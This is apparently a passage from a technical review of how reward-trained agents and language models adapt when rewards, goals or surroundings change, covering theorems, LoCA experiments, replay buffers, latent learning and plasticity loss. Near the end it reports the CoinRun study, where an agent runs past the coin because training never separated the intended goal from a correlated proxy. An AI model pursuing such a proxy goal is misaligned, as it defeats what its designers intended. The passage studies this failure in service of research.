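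Their model writes a response of N tokens, which are small units of text, and chooses each from v possibilities. Every prompt has exactly one correct response. Training adjusts only the model's last layer, which scores the possible next tokens using fixed features of the text so far. They also assume that some setting of this layer scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least g whenever the earlier tokens are correct.

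If the base model already gives the correct response with probability p, a version of policy-gradient training can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

(1/p + 1/ε)/g²

checks of the reward, apart from logarithmic factors. One version of the method shows where the terms come from. The model tries once on each of about 1/(g²ε) prompts and searches for the right response only when its first attempt fails. Because of the margin, it makes only about 1/g² mistakes in total, and each search takes about 1/p attempts. Once it finds the right response, the update works just as if a teacher had supplied it.

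The number of attempts training needs therefore depends mostly on the problems that the base model finds hardest. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a base model has at least a 2% chance of solving each of 90 but does no better than random guessing on the other ten. Training can bring the error rate down to about 10% with searches of around 50 attempts. To reach 5%, the model must also solve some of the ten hard problems, and the search for each may take v^N attempts, which is 10,000 for a four-digit code (v = 10, N = 4) and ten billion for a ten-digit code.

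Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a better algorithm cannot avoid this problem in the worst case. For any learner that uses a base model and a reward for the final answer, some tasks of this kind require a number of reward checks that grows exponentially with response length to improve much beyond the base model. A better pre-training method doesn't remove the problem in general. In their setting, a base model trained on too few examples may do no better than chance on the hard problems, while one trained on enough examples to avoid this can already reach nearly the desired error rate without reward.

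They illustrated the barrier with an artificial task that had 128-token responses and prompts in 32 clusters. For prompts at the centres of four clusters, the base model gave the correct response less than once in a trillion attempts. Rewarding the complete response improved none of those four, but rewarding each correct token improved them on average. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems and found some on which both failed in all 64 attempts. This comparison is weaker evidence, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of failing all 64.

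Rewarding each step reduces the search because the learner can get one part right before moving on. If a lock clicks after every correct digit, a random guesser needs about ten attempts for each digit and 40 for the whole code, rather than 10,000. Each guess now succeeds one time in ten, so its reward carries about 0.47 bits, more than 300 times as much as before. This agrees with what Clay and colleagues found when they gave partial credit for getting closer to a film quotation. But in both cases, whoever designs the reward must be able to recognise a partly correct answer.

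The common practice of penalising a model for moving away from its starting point adds another dependence on the base model. Clay and colleagues write the training objective as the reward divided by a constant c, minus a measure of how far the policy has moved. The policy that maximises this objective satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/c)

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. The symbol ∝ means that one must rescale the values so that the probabilities add up to 1. If c is 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. A correct code with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 would then reach about 69%, but one that started at one in a trillion would reach only about 1 in 45 million. Training with this penalty would leave the second code very unlikely even if the search had somehow found it. A weaker penalty would allow a larger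 change, but would also do less to preserve the model's existing behaviour.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) reach a similar conclusion about search. They showed that exploration with a reasonable amount of computation requires the base model to have some form of coverage, which roughly means that it already gives enough probability to good responses. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's work, the requirement depends on the target error rate, so the same base model can be good enough for one target but not for a stricter one.

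These are worst-case results for models with fixed features, reliable rewards and one right answer to each prompt. They don't settle whether, on ordinary tasks, practice on easier problems would make harder ones solvable. But the difficulty can arise naturally when facts change, because a model that is confident in an old answer may give the new one less probability than random guessing would. Its past success then makes the search for the new answer longer. Stating the new answer in the prompt can raise that probability before any training.

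### What capable agents must have learned

Another group of theorems describes what an agent must know if it already performs well. An early example is the theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarise it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but it establishes much less than that, since a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can satisfy it.

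Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a stronger result about agents that cope with changed surroundings. They describe the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. An intervention may then change the situation, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value, and the agent has to decide well without further training. If it decides optimally after every intervention of a broad class, then in almost all such tasks one can work out from its decisions the causal relations and probabilities among all the variables that affect the payoff. If it is only nearly optimal, one can work out an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak relations.

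The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that treating a patient is worse than doing nothing by 1 unit in situation B, and better by an unknown amount x in situation A. We tell the agent that A will occur with probability w and B otherwise. Treatment is the better choice when wx − (1 − w) is above zero. If an optimal agent starts to recommend treatment when w passes 0.25, then x must be 3, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. With enough combinations of interventions, an observer can recover the rest of the causal model from the agent's choices in a similar way.

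Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent's chance of achieving any goal up to that depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

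√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In one example, a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We ask an agent to press it 50 times and give it two ways to succeed. It can go left first and have the door open at most r times, or go right first and have the door open more than r times. A good agent chooses the more likely result, so it goes right if r is 20 and left if r is 45. An optimal agent switches between r = 34 and r = 35, which shows that it expects the door to open about 35 times in 50. These goals have a depth of 101, and for a perfect agent the bound on the error is 0.065, roughly the uncertainty left after watching 50 presses.

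Richens and colleagues also show that no equivalent argument exists for agents that care only about the next state, because such an agent can be optimal even if its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

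*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below a half. Below that limit, an agent cannot avoid learning the probabilities by acting at random. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options in the lever example succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best possible agent. It can therefore meet the condition with δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the lever. The paper also extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, and shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough.

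These theorems apply to reward-trained agents because they do not depend on how an agent learned. If reward-based training produces an agent with the required abilities, then its policy contains a model of the world, even if its designers used a model-free method. Like the animal experiments, this counts against the view that reward can only produce reflexes. Richens and colleagues also conclude that the difficulty of learning how the world works limits how general any agent can become, and that model-free methods cannot avoid this limit.

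The theorems do not show that reward will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that a simple reward is enough to learn it. The training data may also lack the information needed to learn it. For example, a barometer falls when a storm is near, but someone who has only observed barometers and weather cannot tell from their correlation whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. An agent trained on such observations has no basis for preferring the right causal model until it sees an intervention or makes a further assumption.

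Finding a model in the policy also does not show that the agent uses it, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not establish whether the agent plans with the model. An agent could store the right action for every goal and situation in an enormous table. If the table is good enough, the theorem applies, and an observer can extract the transition probabilities from it. The theorem covers this agent as well as one that plans, but only the planner can easily take in the information that a corridor has closed. The agent with the table has the same trouble as a learner with stored values.

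The conditions also limit what the theorems show about change. Richens and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities stay the same, so they study new goals but not new facts. Richens and Everitt do allow the surroundings to change, but their main argument assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, since an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if it were told. Their theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its later surroundings, such as navigating a maze, although they expect the result to extend to such tasks.

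Even a very good agent may know little about rare events. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the error bound for a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 is about 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot learn a good enough model beforehand will have to keep learning as it acts.

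### How reward can train a policy to weigh evidence

Training can prepare an agent for such learning if it presents many tasks instead of one. In meta-reinforcement learning, each episode uses a new task from some collection. The policy isn't told which task it has, but it remembers what has happened so far in the episode. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) argues that such training leads to nearly optimal strategies that behave as if they contained a probabilistic model of the tasks. An optimal strategy here is that of a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with the true frequencies of the tasks as its probabilities, updates those probabilities correctly after each observation, and acts to earn the most reward on average.

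The argument is easiest to see for the last action of an episode. Write h for everything the policy has observed so far. Its average reward for action a is

E[r | h, a] = Σ P(task | h) E[r | task, a]

where the sum runs over all the tasks. The term P(task | h) is the probability of each task in the light of the evidence, which is exactly what Bayes' rule calculates. Training never has to compute it separately. Tasks that fit the history well occur more often among the episodes with that history, so their rewards count for more in the average. For earlier actions, the reward in this formula includes what the policy can earn later, which may make it worthwhile to try something just to learn from it.

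A two-armed bandit is a choice between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. Suppose that in every episode one lever pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that a coin toss decides which is which. The policy pulls the left lever and wins. Since a win there is four times as likely if left is the better lever, the odds on left rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability that it is better rises to 0.8. The expected reward for another pull on the left is

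0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and for a pull on the right it is 0.32. After a loss, the two figures change places.

Suppose the untrained policy makes its second pull at random, so its average reward is 0.5. After a win on the left, pulling left again has an average advantage of +0.18, and switching has an average advantage of −0.18. The policy-gradient update therefore makes staying more likely after a win and, for the same reason, switching more likely after a loss. A policy that learns this rule averages 0.68 on the second pull, while one that always pulls the same lever averages 0.5. Without memory, the policy couldn't use the result of the first pull and could average no more than 0.5 on the second.

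Over a longer episode, the policy needs to store only one number. It adds 1 for each result that favours the left lever (a win on the left or a loss on the right) and subtracts 1 for each result that favours the right. It pulls left when the total is positive and right when it is negative. Ortega and colleagues similarly describe a trained policy's memory as a mechanism that tracks the statistics sufficient for the next decision. After training, the number can change with every pull while the weights stay fixed.

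*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks actually learn this, using prediction and bandit tasks. The trained agents behaved much like Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough for each kind of agent to simulate the other approximately. The paper also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of this kind of training, which means that further training has no tendency to change it. Training is not guaranteed to reach that point from every starting point, and a network with too little memory could not represent the best policy.

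"Optimal" here means optimal for the collection of tasks used in training. Suppose the levers never change places within a training episode. After ten straight wins on the left, the total is 10, and the Bayes-optimal policy will keep pulling left until it has seen 11 losses in a row. In training, the first few losses after such a streak are probably bad luck. If someone secretly swaps the levers, the policy will be very slow to switch, even though it is doing exactly what its training rewarded.

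Now suppose the levers have a 10% chance of swapping places after each pull during training. However many wins it has seen, the best policy never gives more than about an 87% probability that left will still be better on the next pull. One loss reduces this to 60%, and a second reduces it to 32%, so the policy switches to right. The training method is the same as before, but it now produces a policy that adapts to reversals because the training tasks included them. If a kind of change never occurs in training, the optimal policy gives it zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise that. A real network might still respond usefully to such a change, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

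### Why the limits allow rapid adaptation

The limits on reward and the speed of a trained bandit player concern different information. Reward-based training has to put a rule for using evidence into the weights. For the second pull in the bandit, there are only four fixed rules, because the policy can stay or switch after a win and stay or switch after a loss. Two bits are enough to identify the best rule, and training can gather them over many episodes. In each new episode, the first pull gives the policy about 0.28 bits of information on which lever is better. The policy carries that information in its memory, without another update to the weights.

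The same distinction applies to the code. If the prompt in every training episode states a new code, the reward can strengthen the rule "enter the code in the prompt". No single code helps across episodes, so the reward does little to reinforce memorizing one. Once the model follows the rule, a new prompt that states a code can give it 13.3 bits of information that no reward supplied.

Training still depends on the starting model, because reward can strengthen a way of using evidence only if the policy sometimes shows it. A bandit player that acts at random will switch after half its losses, which is often enough for training to reinforce switching. If a language model ignored every correction in its prompt, training would have no correct response to reinforce. This kind of rapid adaptation also lasts only as long as the memory. When the episode ends and the system loses its record of the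 code, someone must state the code again, or further training must write it into the weights, and that training is subject to the same limits on learning from reward.

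## Experiments on artificial agents when rewards, goals or surroundings change

Researchers can stop an artificial agent's learning at any moment, read out the reward it predicts in each place, and rerun the same training with one part replaced. Several groups have used this control to adapt the devaluation and latent learning experiments for agents trained with reward.

### A reward that changes in one place

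*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment most similar to the devaluation test. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The agent moves about a simulated world with two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and an episode finishes when it reaches either one. In Phase 1, reaching T1 earns a reward of 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, and the agent trains until its learning has settled. In Phase 2, the experimenters cut T1's reward to 1 and start the agent only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it receives the new reward many times but sees nothing of the rest of the world. In Phase 3, it can start anywhere again. The experimenters regularly pause the learning, place the agent about midway between the goals, and record how often it goes to T2, which is now the better choice.

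Only the reward at T1 has changed, but this alters the best action almost everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 in their simplest world. With that discount, a reward of 4 is worth about as much as a reward of 2 that is 23 steps nearer, since 0.97²³ is roughly a half. Before the change, the agent should head for T1 unless T2 is at least 23 steps nearer. Afterwards, it should head for T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps nearer.

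One spot is 10 steps from T1 and 14 from T2. After Phase 1, the stored value of heading for T1 from there is 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95, and the stored value of heading for T2 is 2 × 0.97¹⁴ = 1.31. Phase 2 lowers the stored values inside the zone but not these two, because the agent never visits the spot in that phase. A planner recalculates the value of heading for T1 as 1 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 and heads for T2 instead.

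The LoCA regret measures how much further training the agent needs in Phase 3:

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) Δ

Here f_i is the fraction of runs in the i-th test that reach T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. For example, if tests come every 1,000 steps and the agent reaches T2 in 0%, 40% and 90% of runs in the first three tests and in all runs after that, its regret is (1 + 0.6 + 0.1) × 1,000 = 1,700. An agent that worked out the consequences of the new reward during Phase 2 has a regret of 0.

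Van Seijen and colleagues compared several simple methods in a grid 25 squares long and four wide. They also measured the regret of agents that learned the new task from scratch, without the first two phases:

| Method | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (stored values) | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ) (stored values, with credit spread over recent steps) | 30,090 | 14,920 |
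| Full planning with a learned model | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with a tenth of the learning rate | 78,790 | 0 |
| Learned model, but updating only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |

The planner with the reduced learning rate took longer than either stored-value method to learn the task from scratch, yet its LoCA regret was zero. Learning speed on a single task is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle a change. Van Seijen and colleagues proposed their test partly because researchers often judge agents by that speed.

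The next test used a public reimplementation of MuZero, a DeepMind agent that had mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it learned. The task was a variant of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill too steep for its engine. T1 was the top of the hill and T2 was standing nearly still at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 in the best of six settings and 6,120 in the worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Although MuZero could plan with a learned model, it still needed to experience the rest of the world again before it reliably chose T2.

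A further experiment in the grid, in which Van Seijen and colleagues trained models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead, suggested a reason. The five-step model learned a task from scratch fastest, but its LoCA regret was 34,770, compared with 1,680 for the one-step model. Where an agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in the meantime. The five-step model had learned its predictions while the agent was heading for T1, so they reflected that old behaviour. The successor representation has a related weakness.

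### Agents that learn a model and still fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They argued that the size of the regret reveals little, because almost any method can relearn the task by trial and error in Phase 3. In their version, an agent passes if it comes close to the best possible reward in Phase 1 and again in Phase 2, while its training is still confined to the zone around T1. Test runs start from points throughout the environment. An agent that never masters the original task neither passes nor fails. PlaNet, which plans from camera images, had been in this category in the 2020 experiments because it could not solve Mountain Car.

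Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planners in the grid. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one passed. That planner used a one-step model and kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen squares, so what it learned about T1 could spread through the whole grid. Another used the same kind of model but recalculated only the value of the square it was standing on, which in Phase 2 was always inside the zone. The third failed because it predicted two steps ahead. The two planners that failed also earned less in Phase 2 than Sarsa(λ), which kept walking to T1 and collecting its reward of 1, because they mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing. Partly correcting a plan can therefore be worse than continuing the old behavior.

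The more demanding test used PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model of the world from images and use it to choose actions. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), Dreamer's world model contains neural networks that predict the next image, the reward, whether the episode will continue and how the agent's compressed description of the scene will change. The agent trains these networks together on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of its past experience.

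Wan and colleagues had these agents control a simulated arm with two joints and rewarded them for every moment its tip spent on a target. The two targets, T1 and T2, were in opposite corners. Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted in Phase 2. To find out why, the researchers examined the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted for each position of the arm. When the agent kept its whole replay buffer, the model still predicted too much reward at T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of Phase 2 and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, the model's prediction became correct for T1 but was badly wrong everywhere else.

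The error at T1 comes from averaging. If a share q of the stored visits to T1 carry the new reward of 1 and the rest carry the old reward of 4, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts 4 − 3q. With equal numbers of old and new visits, it predicts 2.5. T2 pays 2, so the agent still prefers T1, leaving aside differences in distance. It comes to prefer T2 only when the new visits outnumber the old by more than two to one. The agent has plenty of evidence that the reward has changed, but its training gives visits from before and after the change equal weight.

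A smaller buffer discards the old visits to T1 sooner, but it also discards the agent's only records of the rest of the world. The agent needs those records because a neural network uses many of the same weights for different places, so training it on one corner changes its predictions elsewhere unless samples from elsewhere keep correcting them. This loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new is called catastrophic forgetting.

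Wan and colleagues supported this explanation with a simpler agent, whose model gave each region of the world mostly its own adjustable numbers, so learning about one region barely affected the others. After they also changed which states the agent planned from, it adapted almost perfectly in Mountain Car. They then built a version with neural networks and tried many buffer sizes and two ways of sampling from the buffer, but it did not adapt properly under any of these settings. When they continued Phase 2 for longer, the model eventually stopped predicting the reward at T2 altogether.

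### Forgetting only what is out of date

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved this problem by changing which samples the agent deletes. When their buffer is full, it deletes the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood as the new one, whereas an ordinary buffer deletes the oldest sample overall. After the reward at T1 changes, new samples from T1 replace old ones from there, while samples from T2 and the route to it stay in the buffer.

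The agent first has to learn which situations are neighbours, because two images that look alike may be many actions apart. The researchers therefore let it act at random at the start and trained a network f to give each situation s a position f(s). Training pulled together the positions of situations separated by one action and pushed others apart. Two situations count as neighbours if their positions are closer than a chosen threshold, and the buffer keeps only a limited number of samples from any neighbourhood.

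With this buffer, the neural-network agent that had failed in Mountain Car came close to the best possible reward in Phase 2. The buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer for the task. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed the test on the two-target arm, and DreamerV2 passed a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2's model now predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer, the prediction stayed at about 2.5, the value expected from an equal mix of old and new visits.

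In a grid world with 256 states, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers briefly did almost as well, then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues suggest that for a while the buffers held enough new visits to T1 to correct its estimated reward and enough old samples to preserve the rest of what the agents had learned. They attribute the later decline to old samples leaving the buffer. That cannot be quite right for the larger buffer, which kept every sample, although old samples would have made up a shrinking share of the agent's training data.

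These experiments can establish causes that cannot be established by observing a finished product. The two versions of DreamerV2 had the same task and the same kind of world model, but only the version with local forgetting adapted, so training with reward did not make the failure with the ordinary buffer unavoidable. But these agents differ greatly from large language models. They started with random weights, had experience of only one small world, and could learn of a change only by experiencing it. A language model is trained on text about many changes before its reward training begins, and a user can tell it about a new one. The experiments therefore identify mechanisms to look for in language models, but do not predict how those models will behave.

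The fix handles changes in reward but not changes in how the world works. A blocked passage, for example, would alter the distances between situations, so the agent would have to relearn which ones are neighbours. The fix also relies on random movement to reach all the relevant places at the start. In the arm task a goal was only about 25 actions away, and longer tasks would require better planning. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) took a different approach to the same problem, giving the agent separate models for different parts of the world so that correcting one would not change the others.

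PlaNet, MuZero and DreamerV2 date from 2018 to 2020, and their results are not a substitute for tests of newer agents, some of which use their memories differently. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) describes Curious Replay, which trains more often on experience that the model predicted badly. If a reward falls from 4 to 1, this should at first make the agent train more on the new reward, because the model still predicts 4. But once the prediction has fallen, the old visits have the large errors, so choosing samples by the size of their error does not reveal which of two conflicting memories is out of date.

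### Finding a goal that never earned reward

In the LoCA test, the agent earns reward at both goals before anything changes, whereas Tolman's rats learned their way around a maze before it contained any food. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, looked for a similar ability in neural networks, using mazes and several kinds of text.

In the reward-trained version, an agent that could see only nearby squares walked through mazes that each had 49 rooms and 20 objects. In each maze, the researchers sent it to 15 of the objects and never to the other five, although it passed those five many times. They left out a different five in each maze, so the agent could learn what every kind of object looked like and how to walk to one. They also trained it to reconstruct what it saw, which encouraged it to register objects that earned it no reward. When they later sent it to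 one of the five, it did far worse than with the trained objects, and some of its successes came simply from searching the maze.

The text experiments separate storing information from using it more clearly. The researchers created 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 ordinary symbols with code symbols. Training included the full definition of every codebook and messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks these messages never used certain symbols. The trained network could recite the full definitions, including the unused symbols, and could encode messages containing those symbols when the definition was in its input. Without the definition, its score on such messages was close to zero. The same thing happened with statements of the form "Plato taught Aristotle". The network could complete the statement, and could reverse it when it was in the input, but could not say from memory who had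 taught Aristotle.

The text networks learned by predicting the next symbol, and one version of the maze agent learned by copying ideal routes. Both had the same difficulty as the reward-trained agent, so the difficulty comes from learning in the weights more generally. Training adjusts the weights to answer the question being trained on, and the network may store information that could answer another question in a form it cannot use for that purpose.

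Before each task, Lampinen and colleagues then gave the systems several episodes or documents from their past experience, including at least one that contained the information they needed. The networks now encoded messages with the unused symbols and reversed the held-out statements very well. The maze agents also improved significantly, but still did much worse than on trained objects. When a past experience is put back into the input, the system can use it through in-context adaptation, even for purposes that the original training did not serve.

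Several control experiments support this account. Neither much larger training batches nor irrelevant documents helped, so the benefit came from the content of the memories. The systems also needed practice using the information available to them. When the researchers removed the training examples that contained both a statement and its reverse, the score on held-out reversals reached only about 12%, even with the right memory supplied. The equivalent change left the codebook score at about 6%. Agents also failed to find the untrained objects if they had trained with one goal per episode instead of five in the same maze, or in 100 mazes instead of 3,072. These results fit the mathematical argument that, in meta-reinforcement learning, the policy learns to use evidence because its training tasks repeatedly require it.

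This result has two qualifications. First, a network can sometimes answer a new question by association, without retrieving a memory. In another test, a network that had learned about many birds could often work out a missing fact about eagles this way, and its performance fell when the researchers removed such clues. Second, retrieval was far easier for these systems than it is for a rat, because the researchers selected the relevant memory for them. For the agents that copied ideal routes, they even had to choose memories that began near the agent's current position. The experiments show what a good memory could contribute, but not how a system would find the right episode among thousands.

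### Practice without reward in language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found latent learning in language models. They gave each model mathematics problems and had it write four attempts at each. Equal rewards give group-based training no signal, so Xiong and colleagues set every advantage to 1, which reinforced each attempt, right or wrong. They then continued with ordinary rewards for correct answers, and compared the outcome with that of models trained with rewards throughout. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests, in per cent:

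| Model | At the start | No rewards | Rewards only | No rewards, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved without reward, and all six finished slightly higher when an unrewarded stage came before the rewarded one. The advantage in the last column is small, though, and partly rests on very few problems. Qwen 1.5B gained the most, 3.1 points, but about 2.5 of those came from two competition tests with 30 and 40 problems, on which it solved five more problems in total. Xiong and colleagues also report each model's best average score, which favours models that peaked by chance. They list 500 training steps for both kinds of training.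 If each stage ran that long, the two-stage models trained for twice as many steps as the models they beat.

The larger gains in the unrewarded stage need a different explanation. Llama 8B's score on a test of school arithmetic problems rose from 23% to 64%, even though it received no information about which answers were right. Meta, the model's developer, had reported about 84% on the same test under other conditions, so the low starting score probably reflects how the model presented or finished its answers more than its ability to do the arithmetic.

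The training formula is one possible explanation for this improvement. If all attempts counted equally, the updates would cancel out on average, because raising the probability of some responses means lowering that of others. But the formula divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a 100-word response counts ten times as much as a 1,000-word one. At the first update, this has the same average effect as rewarding each response with one divided by its length. A model that kept writing until it hit the length limit could score higher just by learning to stop sooner.

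Xiong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the improvement. It gives the policy after an update as

π* = min[(1 + ε)π_old, τπ_ref]

where π_old is the policy that wrote the attempts, π_ref is the original model, ε limits the size of the change and τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem shows that π* is at least as good as the original, provided that π_old has already shifted towards more useful words. At the start of training, π_old and π_ref are the same, and the formula gives back the original model. The theorem is therefore consistent with no improvement at all, and leaves open why the first useful shift should happen.

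They also trained two models to operate computer and phone screens. The smaller one improved greatly without reward, choosing the right type of action 67.3% of the time on one test, up from 38.3%. The larger one rose only from 55.7% to 57.7% and got slightly worse on several other measures. This pattern is consistent with a model learning the expected way of responding, which the larger model already did fairly well. It is less like latent learning, because the rats learned facts about a particular maze and used them when a new goal appeared, whereas these models practised the same kind of task they were later tested on.

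### Networks that gradually stop learning

An agent can recover from a change through further training only if its network can still learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, that long training can erode this ability. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network got worse at learning new tasks, regardless of how well it remembered old ones.

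The effect is harder to demonstrate with reward-based training because, as Dohare and colleagues point out, an agent's behaviour determines what data it sees. An agent that stops improving may have lost the ability to learn, or it may have stopped collecting useful experience. They used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to train a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for moving forward, and abruptly changed the friction between its feet and the ground every two million steps. The ant learned to walk at first but did worse and worse as the changes went on, until it failed almost completely. Adjusting the optimiser, which sets the size of each weight change, made the failure less severe but did not prevent it.

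Dohare and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of something that a new network has in abundance. Its random starting weights make its units, the small computing elements in each layer, respond in many different ways, and training can build on whichever responses prove useful. After long training, many units have stopped responding or duplicate one another, and some weights have grown very large. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units. It tracks how useful each unit is with a running average:

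u ← ηu + (1 − η)|h| Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, the sum runs over the weights w that carry this output to the next layer, and η, just below 1, makes the average change slowly. A unit gets a low score if its output is close to zero or its outgoing weights are small. At each update the method replaces a tiny proportion of the units in a layer, starting with the lowest-scoring. With a rate of one in 10,000, a layer of 256 units would lose one about every 39 updates. The replacement gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on the network's behaviour until training changes its outgoing weights. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, because they would otherwise have the lowest scores.

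With this method, or with a penalty on large weights, the ant could keep learning as the friction changed. An agent may therefore fail to adapt after long training because of the condition of its network, even when the reward contains all the information it needs. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, a 2025 paper by Hongyao Tang and colleagues, linked the problem to interference. They found that as networks lost plasticity, training on one batch of experience increasingly changed their outputs for situations outside the batch. Limiting these changes helped agents keep learning across several series of tasks.

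A network that can still learn may nevertheless forget what it learned earlier. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Robot Locomotion* describes a simulated four-legged robot that faced a series of faults, such as a dead leg, a leg that moved the wrong way, or random disturbance in its movements. Methods that protect important weights from change could not preserve the robot's earlier skills, which declined notably after several faults. Replaying old experience worked better, but performance still fell. The paper suggests that walking is especially fragile because even small changes in the weights can spoil it. A robot that has adapted to a broken leg may therefore walk badly once someone repairs the leg.

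### A coin that had always been in the same place

Agents can also fail after a change because their training never distinguished the intended goal from something that always accompanied it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers froze the agent's weights and put the coin elsewhere, the agent could see the coin and still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running to the right had earned just as much reward in training as going for the coin, so the rewards didn't distinguish the two. When the researchers placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, the failure became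 much less common.

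## Experiments on language models whose training data is fully known

Researchers could explain the CoinRun agent's mistake because they controlled every level it had trained on. Ordinary language models learn from too much text for researchers to have that control. If a model keeps to an old habit despite evidence against it, researchers can't easily work out how strong the habit was, or how much evidence should have been enough to overturn it.

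Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, wrote all the training text themselves, so they knew exactly what it contained. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games, then trained them further with reward. At any point in a game, they could calculate what an ideal player would do and compare it with what the model did before and after the reward training.

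### A puzzle with a known right answer

In each game, one or more obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest, but 20% of the time it fails at random. In a few games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. The player sees the same message, "nothing", after either kind of failure.

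Suppose the rule changes in 5% of games. After k failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has changed as

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

One failure with the key raises π, the probability that the hammer will work, from 5% to 21%. A second raises it to 57%, and a third to 87%. With one attempt left, the player wins with probability π by using the hammer and 0.8 × (1 − π) by using the key. These are equal when π is 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

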